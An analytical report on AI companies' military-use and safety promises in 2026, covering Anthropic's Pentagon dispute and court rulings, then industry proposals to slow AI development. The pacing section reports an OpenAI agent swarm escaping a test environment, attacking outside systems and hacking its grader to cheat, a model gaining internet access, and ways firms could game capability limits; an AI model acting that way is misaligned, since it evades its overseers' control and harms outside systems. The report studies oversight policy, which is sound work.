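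Google removed both bans in February 2025. In a post, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI. They wanted companies and governments with shared values to build AI that "supports national security". The new principles commit Google to human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but list no forbidden uses. Hassabis and Manyika didn't explain which national security work the old principles had prevented, although those principles already allowed a good deal of such work.

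Google's defence business has since grown. In July 2025 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*. That December Google's Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff.

### OpenAI's ban on military use

OpenAI's ban was broader and clearer. Until January 2024, its usage policy prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare". OpenAI then deleted "military and warfare" but kept a ban on using its services to develop or use weapons. It presented the new policy as clearer and easier to read, and The Intercept noticed the deletion within days. OpenAI said that some national security work fitted its mission, such as helping a Pentagon research agency secure open-source software.

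In December 2024 OpenAI agreed to help Anduril, an arms manufacturer, defend American forces against drones. A system that shoots down drones is a weapon by most definitions, so even the narrower ban now depended on a distinction between attack and defence that the policy didn't make.

OpenAI's ban on military use was early by the standard applied to the other promises, because the company had no military customers to lose when it made the ban. Being early did not make the ban last. OpenAI seems to have dropped it at about the time it began to want such customers, so it never had to turn away business it wanted in order to keep the ban.

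### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic never promised to stay out of military work. In November 2024 it joined Palantir, a defence software company, and Amazon to offer Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial terms and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But the Pentagon terms had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

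Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for limiting Claude's use in autonomous weapons and in surveillance. He told the Pentagon that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be very grave. He argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might be allowed to buy the location records of millions of people. No human staff could read them all, but an AI system could use them to build a profile of each person.

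These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. Outsiders can therefore tell whether Anthropic insisted on the limits, but not whether the Pentagon respected them.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but not these two. In January Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar clause in every AI contract. *When the Court Said Orwellian* quotes the accompanying strategy: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

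Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic published the version of its safety policy that dropped its promise to pause. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree to provide Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to force it to comply.

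Amodei replied on the 26th that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

### Two designations and two courts

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

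| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose actions create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Why the court thought the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

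In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. The two limits had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and raised no security concern about the company. Hegseth's alternative threat would have treated Claude as essential, which made little sense if he thought it was dangerous. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a possible contract.

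Michael's four-page memo was the government's entire written justification. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But the evidence showed that Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government largely dropped that claim. Lin also ruled that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond beforehand and that Hegseth had no authority to order a boycott, but she left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

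The appeals court viewed much the same events differently. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. The Pentagon could not avoid this by keeping an old version, since it couldn't use AI systems "trapped in amber". The 2018 law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. In the majority's view, whether the law applies "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so good intentions were no defence.

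Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces the terms of its contract. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and being treated as a national security threat.

CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling could turn the law into a way to coerce suppliers. CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, but its concern is reasonable. A supplier that refuses a customer's terms can expect to lose the sale. If the refusal can also count as a security risk, the supplier could lose work with the customer's other contractors too, which makes any promise to limit military use more expensive to keep.

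On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians were among those who supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

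The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, while Lin's ruling blocks the wider boycott.

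### Who took the work?

OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI for classified work within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. OpenAI (2026) listed three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. The first two nearly match Anthropic's. OpenAI also claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than Anthropic's.

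The contract was less strict than this list suggests. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes". The contract bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons and sets out how officials can approve them. An approved weapon could be lawful and still cross the line that Anthropic had drawn.

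After criticism, including from its own staff, OpenAI had the surveillance terms strengthened within days. The new terms prohibit deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data the government has bought. This covers much of what worried Amodei and suggests that the Pentagon would accept a written limit on surveillance if it was willing to work with the supplier.

OpenAI also relies on technical controls that Anthropic didn't have. It keeps its models in the cloud, not on drones or other equipment in the field, and runs classifiers that it says will let it check whether anyone crosses its red lines. If these controls work as OpenAI describes, they may be more useful than a clause that nobody can check. They also give OpenAI more ability to interfere with a running system than Anthropic had. Under the appeals court's reading of the 2018 law, that could become a reason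 to designate OpenAI too.

A few days before Anthropic's deadline, xAI accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful use" standard for classified work, Axios reported. Google followed in April, according to The Information. Its reported agreement said the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful operations. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that, as of September, the Pentagon expected to finish moving its classified AI work off Claude by October.

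Anthropic's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from getting advanced AI. The refusal may have helped to get limits into rival developers' contracts, since by then every developer was negotiating in public. But those limits are weaker than the ones Anthropic wanted.

### What did refusing cost Anthropic?

Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most about $100 million a year. Anthropic announced annualised revenue of $14 billion in February 2026, so the agreement made up less than 1% of its business.

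The threatened loss was far bigger. Anthropic told the California court that if all the measures took effect, it would lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients linked to the Pentagon. It put the total loss for 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers asked the company what the designation meant for them, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

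Anthropic probably lost much less than it feared, because Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, four weeks after they began. A plausible guess at the loss is a few hundred million dollars a year, from the Pentagon agreement and part of the contractors' military business, but this can't be checked because Anthropic hasn't published how much it earned from those contractors. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the other designation, it described the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

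The threatened loss matters more than the actual one in judging the promise, because when Amodei refused, he could not know that a judge would block the boycott, and Hegseth had told him in person what the consequences would be. Of the promises examined so far, this one faced by far the clearest test of whether a developer would accept serious losses to keep its word.

Anthropic also gained from refusing. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store within days. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting their rival, which suggests that the refusal helped Anthropic's reputation among potential hires. The government's lawyers pointed out that the company's valuation had risen since the dispute began. But Anthropic's sales were already growing very quickly, so it's hard to say how much of the increase was due to the dispute.

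The government still wanted Anthropic's technology. In April the company briefed officials on Mythos, a new model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. According to news reports that month, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. Refusing might have done more harm to a developer with a less capable model.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The government's main argument is democratic. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress and the courts decide what those forces may lawfully do, but nobody elected Amodei. Anthropic's two limits may seem reasonable, but another supplier might prohibit the use of its software to defend a country its owner dislikes. Hegseth told Amodei that his concerns were "understandable" but that the Pentagon's other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over it.

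Armed forces also need to know that their equipment will work when they need it. Michael complained that Anthropic had suggested officials call the company in real time if they wanted an exception to one of its limits. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad, which media reports linked to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

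The Pentagon also said it did not want to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the Pentagon did not want autonomous weapons that "operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. This weakens the government's case more than it helps it, because if the Pentagon had no interest in these uses, it could have accepted the limits and given up little. It may have feared arguments over borderline cases, but it could have negotiated clearer definitions.

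Part of the case for developer limits is that Anthropic, having trained and tested Claude, was better placed than the Pentagon to know when it was likely to fail. An engine manufacturer doesn't usurp the air force's authority by saying its engine is unsafe above a certain temperature. This argument supports the limit on autonomous weapons better than the one on surveillance, which Amodei defended largely by arguing that the law was out of date. That is a political judgment that Anthropic has no special authority to make, though a company doesn't need special authority to decline to sell something.

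A limit that both sides agree to in advance is also very different from a power to switch off a system during a battle. The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits when it first bought Claude. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and it had at least three to choose from. The democratic argument is a good reason for the government to switch suppliers, but a much weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude in work unrelated to the military.

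The argument would be stronger if one developer were far ahead of the others. The Pentagon would then have no real alternative, and the developer's terms would become military policy without anyone having voted for them. When several suppliers are comparable, the government can turn to another one, so a single company's limits do little to constrain it or to prevent the uses they prohibit.

### Why did this promise hold?

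| Developer | Did the text survive? | Did the developer follow it? | Did keeping it cost anything? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | No, removed after almost seven years | Apparently, though critics disputed some contracts | The Maven renewal, and perhaps a chance at a larger contract |
| OpenAI | No, removed in January 2024 | No known breach before then | Nothing known |
| Anthropic | Yes, as of November 2026 | Yes, it refused to remove the two limits | Its Pentagon business, with billions more at risk |

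Anthropic's limits had the advantage of being narrow. Anthropic could sell the Pentagon nearly everything it wanted and still keep its word, while Google and OpenAI had to change their policies to enter large parts of the defence market. Specific wording does not explain the difference in outcomes. OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare" was the simplest of the three to understand, and it was the first to be dropped. Anthropic's limits left more room for argument, since "mass surveillance" has no agreed definition.

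How visible a concession would be probably mattered more. OpenAI changed its ban in a routine policy update, at a time it chose. Anthropic had to answer a public demand by a deadline, and everyone would have known if it had given in. Hegseth's ultimatum may therefore have made compromise harder for Anthropic, because accepting his terms would have looked like surrender.

Staff had influence in all three cases, but that influence can fade. Google's employees forced the company to make its promise in 2018. In 2024 Google fired about 50 people after protests over a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and when it removed the promise a year later, employees did not revolt on the scale of 2018. Many of Anthropic's employees had joined because of its stated values, and the company held that dropping the limits would contradict those values. If it had dropped them, Amodei would have had to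 explain the decision to those employees in the same week as the retreat from the pause.

Staff were also committed to the pause promise, so the bigger difference is probably in what Anthropic would have had to give up to keep each promise. Refusing the Pentagon meant losing customers, but Anthropic could go on training models and selling them to everyone else. A pause would have stopped the training on which its whole position in the race depended.

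The two promises also had different purposes. Anthropic gave up the pause partly because it thought stopping alone would not make the world safer if less careful rivals carried on. The same reasoning applied to refusing the Pentagon, which had other suppliers ready. But a promise not to take part in something can be worth keeping even if somebody else does it instead, just as a doctor can refuse to assist at an execution that will go ahead without her. A promise meant to reduce a global risk is much easier to abandon once rivals seem likely to cancel out its effect.

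Anthropic's refusal is only one case, and it might have ended differently. The two sides were exchanging draft contract language until at least 4 March, and the public doesn't know what compromise Anthropic would have accepted. Its limit on weapons may also become harder to keep, because Amodei's stated objection was that Claude was not yet reliable enough, and Anthropic is working to make each new version more reliable.

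## Can rivals keep a promise to slow down together?

In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, largely because it expected other developers to carry on. Seven months later the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with Anthropic's chief executive that AI development should slow down. If rivals actually limit their speed together, which they call pacing, none has to fall behind, so a shared promise should avoid the problem that ended Anthropic's.

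### Why the rivals changed their minds

The change began with OpenAI's accident at Hugging Face in the summer. A swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test environment and attacked outside systems, partly to cheat on their assigned task. OpenAI then announced a two-week pause in some of its training, as ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported on 18 August. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

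On 12 September, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that, within 6 to 12 months, a swarm as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable might take over computers across the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

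Amodei also explained why he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023. Models then could not deceive people or attack computers to any significant extent. Studying them to learn how to control dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models go wrong in ways that researchers can learn from, so he thinks an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

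This is a good argument against pausing early, but it is weaker against agreeing early to slow down later. If developers had agreed in 2018 to slow down once a model broke into another company's systems, the agreement would not have slowed them down for the first eight years. In September 2026, they would then have been arguing about how to apply it instead of whether to have one.

### What pacing would involve

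Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the same sort of access that its employees have.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, chiefly China.

Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

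The other two steps probably cannot work without embedded evaluators, although evaluators do not slow anything down themselves. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can sustain pacing only if each finds out quickly when another speeds up. An evaluator working inside a company could notice within days that it had started a training run it had promised to postpone.

The essay is less specific about speed. Amodei wrote that pacing means taking "adequate time" to make models safe and having outsiders confirm that the company has done so, and that it does not mean halting training or technical progress. He gave no figure for how much time is adequate, so a developer could release a new model every two months and say, perhaps truthfully, that it was pacing itself.

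That vagueness may help explain why Amodei's rivals agreed so quickly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that his essay appeared at 10 a.m. in Washington and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. At 12:30 Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the direction was correct, although "the details need working through".

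Altman also called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. That was the only part of the day's agreement that an outsider could later check.

### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

OpenAI soon had another security incident. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because one of its research models had gained limited access to the internet. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

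The pause was more than most developers have done. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that it came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". There is no reason to doubt this, since a company that trains nothing for eleven days still has to pay for its chips while its rivals keep working.

But the pause was a response to an accident, and OpenAI ended it after changing how it contains its models. It now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These changes fixed a fault and did not commit OpenAI to developing models more slowly. OpenAI did not wait for its rivals to stop, and we can't tell from its pause whether it would slow down when nothing had obviously gone wrong.

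The pause also did not restrict OpenAI's sales. On 29 September, two days before the pause ended, the company held its annual event for software developers. Basu reports that OpenAI announced a wide range of products there that were meant to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant. On the same day, the New York Times reported that people inside OpenAI had warned its executives about safety months before the first of these attacks, and that the executives had dismissed the warnings.

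OpenAI also put off selling shares to the public. In an interview published the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman said the company had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. This is a sensible reason, because public shareholders can be impatient. Delay might hurt OpenAI if investors lose enthusiasm for AI, but it can afford to wait, since it was raising money from private investors that same month. Anthropic, whose chief executive had started the discussion, kept preparing to list its own shares.

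### The White House Accord

President Trump met the heads of the companies on 29 September. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the term that Trump had told federal agencies that day to use instead of "artificial intelligence". The text takes up about a page. Mascellino describes the four layers of control that a company training frontier models should have:

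1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, both in training and in use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from getting into systems they have no business in.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

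Suppose a model in training finds a way to reach the internet. The first layer should detect this. If it doesn't, the internal team or the auditor should discover that the detector is faulty, and the board committee should make sure someone repairs it. Each layer protects against a failure in the one before, as long as its people are willing to report bad news.

The accord is stricter than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which had no outside checks in the 1990s. It also goes further than the White House commitments of 2023 by giving the board a specific job. But it has no safeguard beyond its fourth layer. If a board committee learns that the controls have failed and does nothing, the accord provides no penalty and names nobody outside the company who could step in.

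The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and left open the possibility of the measures one day becoming law. The administration showed little interest in making them law soon. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". He also said at the meeting that "we can win safely", according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, which sounds more like a plan to race carefully than to slow down.

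None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. Seventeen days after the leaders of four frontier developers endorsed a slower pace, their companies signed a joint commitment that did not cover pace.

### Did anything slow down?

Developers kept releasing new models. In October the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first in its index of model intelligence. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and had its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the market by 18 November, eleven weeks later. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 the same month. Musk said on 10 November that xAI's next major model, Grok 5, would overtake Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months, the International Business Times UK reported.

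| Developer | Its leader's position on 12 September | What the company had done by early December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Proposed pacing and promised to admit evaluators | Started working with embedded evaluators, and introduced two new models |
| OpenAI | Agreed | Paused frontier training for eleven days, postponed its share offering, published data on its progress, and released GPT-6.2 Astra |
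| Google | Agreed with the direction | Signed the accord, and released Gemini 4 |
| xAI | Agreed | Signed the accord, and promised to overtake Anthropic |

These releases are weak evidence that anyone broke a promise. Before Amodei wrote his essay, developers had probably already trained much of what they sold in October and November. A slowdown that began in September would affect training first, where outsiders can see very little, and products and rankings only later. The autumn would therefore have looked much the same with or without one.

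OpenAI has since made its own training easier to follow. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published scores for how well 13 of its models predict text, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022. Lower scores are better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed this as "great and rare transparency". Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the scores, which fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast, from February 2026.

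The data come from one company and one test, and the steep part covers less than a year, but they support Amodei's claim that progress had sped up. They also suggest that a developer that keeps a promise to slow down now falls behind faster. If a rival is improving at OpenAI's new rate, a developer that pauses for a day loses as much ground as it once would have in a week.

### A limit on how well a model predicts

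Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use a measure called perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. He acknowledged that publishing perplexity figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but published them because he thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model's predictions are about what comes next in a text. Suppose a model predicts the next three fragments of a line of computer code, one at a time, and gives the correct fragments probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product of these probabilities is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely fragments. A model that gave every correct fragment a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

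OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is about 1.39 in this example. It tests each model before the later stages of training, on code from its own systems that it kept out of the training data. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives the main results. The last two columns below convert them, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

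| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right fragment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would have taken about three years at the rate of progress before 2026, but would take between five and six months at the rate since February.

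On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They suggested using Pachocki's measure to define the limits. For example, companies might agree not to train a model below 0.70 on that measure until their systems for monitoring AI behaviour met a stated standard. Pachocki told MIT Technology Review in December that "we must establish a stopping point".

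This if-then commitment includes a number and applies to all the companies at once. It is much more definite than anything the four leaders endorsed in September. A limit on perplexity also has an advantage over a limit on computing power, because developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same number of chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who makes this point, though he is unsure that perplexity is the right measure for pacing.

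### Why Anthropic thinks the measure is easy to game

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but thought the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) sets out his main points.

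One problem is that each company tests its models on its own code, so the scores aren't comparable. This matters a great deal because, in the table above, only ten percentage points separate GPT-3.5 from a model that does original mathematics. If Anthropic's programmers write slightly more predictable code than OpenAI's, an Anthropic model could reach 0.70 while still being much less capable than an OpenAI model with the same score.

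Kaplan also points out that a model keeps improving after the stage that perplexity measures, when developers use reinforcement learning to reward it for outputs that score well. Two of OpenAI's older models, GPT-4o and o1, score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. A perplexity limit would have treated them as equals because their log-perplexity is almost the same, about 0.904.

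A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep making its models more capable with more reinforcement learning. Kaplan warned that this "may be a more dangerous path". His concern is reasonable, because a model that learns to maximise a score may learn to cheat, and OpenAI's swarm had tried to hack the system that graded it.

An agreed limit would also tempt a company close to the threshold to make its model look worse at prediction than it was. On ordinary tests, companies usually want their models to score well, and critics watch for signs that they have trained on the answers. Under a limit, a company might leave some code out of the first stage of training and add it in the next, after the test. The model would end up knowing the same things but would test below the limit.

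Outside evaluators could fix some of this by writing one secret test, running it on every company's models, and measuring the models again at the end of training. Neither of OpenAI's essays provides for outside checks, according to The Rupture Brief, while Kaplan's reply suggests placing evaluators inside the companies. The two companies' proposals would work better together, because OpenAI's limit needs inspectors and Anthropic has begun to admit some.

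### Is it a bid to write the rules?

David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, responded to the September statements by saying that if OpenAI and Anthropic thought AI should slow down, they should do it themselves without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by established companies to get rules that protect them from competitors.

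Sacks's test can't distinguish an honest company from a cynical one. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither will slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. In that position, an honest company and a cynical one would both call for rules and keep racing until they get them, so doing so doesn't make a company hypocritical.

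But the dare has some merit, because developers can do a good deal alone. OpenAI had just stopped training for eleven days and survived, and Altman himself said that the company didn't need to wait for legislation before addressing safety.

The more worrying version of the charge concerns who would benefit. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Amodei's company was winning the race. It had made a profit two quarters in a row and was about to sell shares.

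Whether a slowdown favours the leader depends on its form. Suppose the leading company is at 10 on a capability scale, its rival is at 8, and each normally gains 4 points a year. If both agree to a speed limit of half their normal pace, the leader is still 2 points ahead after a year. If both agree to a ceiling of 11 until their safeguards improve, the rival catches up within nine months. Anthropic's chief executive has called for a speed limit, and the leaders of OpenAI, which Karpf thinks is behind, have called for ceilings. Each company may well believe in its own proposal, but neither has proposed the version that would most weaken its own position.

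Some of Amodei's other positions are harder to explain as capture. In November he followed his essay with a plan for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists five elements:

- risk assessments;
- testing and auditing;
- embedded evaluators;
- speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development completely;
- pacing of the frontier.

He wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. A company seeking an easy law would usually ask for the opposite on both points. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with him on both but is otherwise critical. Mowshowitz thinks that a company that stays in front to set a good example also makes everyone else move faster.

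The politicians had their own reasons to act. Berkowitz notes that the September statements came 51 days before the midterm elections, when members of Congress were asking to stay in session to deal with AI and Senator Bernie Sanders was trying to ban the most advanced systems. Supporting a moderate slowdown may have looked like the best way to avoid a drastic one. A promise made for such selfish reasons can still be useful, as long as the reasons last. The election was over by the time Anthropic and OpenAI released their November models.

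### May competitors agree to slow down at all?

Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The difficulty is American antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to produce less. An agreement between two AI companies not to release a better model before June would be very similar to an agreement to produce less.

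Good intentions are a weak defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected that argument because the law assumes that competition is good for the public and does not let competitors decide otherwise among themselves.

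Legal risk varies widely among the proposals. A company can admit evaluators or pause its own training without asking anyone. Common safety standards are usually acceptable too, since companies in many industries write them together. Joint limits on speed or capability carry the most legal risk, including the perplexity limit, under which rivals would agree on how good their products may be.

Antitrust law also complicates conditional commitments. In the models of AI races, promises of the form "I will be careful if you are" work best. But if one chief executive makes that offer in public and another accepts it, a customer's lawyer could call the exchange an agreement. Customers who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses.

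Altman is therefore right that companies can begin without an exemption, but Amodei is right that they need help to finish. The companies could ask the Justice Department to say in advance that it wouldn't challenge a particular plan, but that wouldn't stop private lawsuits. Congress could pass an exemption, or it could set the limit itself, so that the companies would be obeying a law instead of making a deal. The White House Accord did none of this. A president's approval may make prosecution unlikely while he is in office, but it doesn't change the statute.

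### What about China?

Even if every American developer kept to an agreed pace, Chinese developers could ignore it. Berkowitz observed that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. Sacks and others argued that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up.

Amodei accepts much of this. He wrote that democracies can slow down only as much as American companies' lead allows, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them and endanger national security.

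If American developers slow down while Chinese developers keep their pace, the Americans can't gain more time for safety work than the length of their lead before the Chinese catch up. Suppose the Americans are eight months ahead and decide to work at half speed. The Chinese close the gap by half a month every month and draw level after 16 months. In that time the Americans make progress that would have taken eight months at their old speed, so they gain eight extra months for safety work. If they slowed to a quarter speed instead, the Chinese would draw level in under 11 months, and the gain would again be eight months.

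Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. If the lead over China is shorter than that, he needs either to lengthen it or to get China to slow down too, and he recommends trying both. He supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China, which should slow its developers. But these restrictions would make it harder to get China to sign an agreement, since the other side would already be trying to slow it down by other means.

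The calculation also assumes that Chinese developers would keep going at full speed on their own. To the extent that they learn from American models and publications, slower American progress would slow them too, and the American lead would last longer.

According to ABC News, Amodei describes possible agreements with China at several levels of difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have both sides test their models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would limit how fast AI can improve itself. Amodei compares this limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles without taking away either side's deterrent. He argues that slowing AI's self-improvement from extremely fast to somewhat fast would give up little strategic advantage.

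The comparison with arms control suggests that rivals may be willing to keep an agreement to slow down, but that they would find it harder to check whether others are keeping it. Satellites could count missile silos, but a data centre looks much the same from above whether it is being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

The US and Chinese governments made a small start in September, when the White House took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents during President Xi Jinping's state visit. But within days of the accord, Trump rejected calls to cooperate with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

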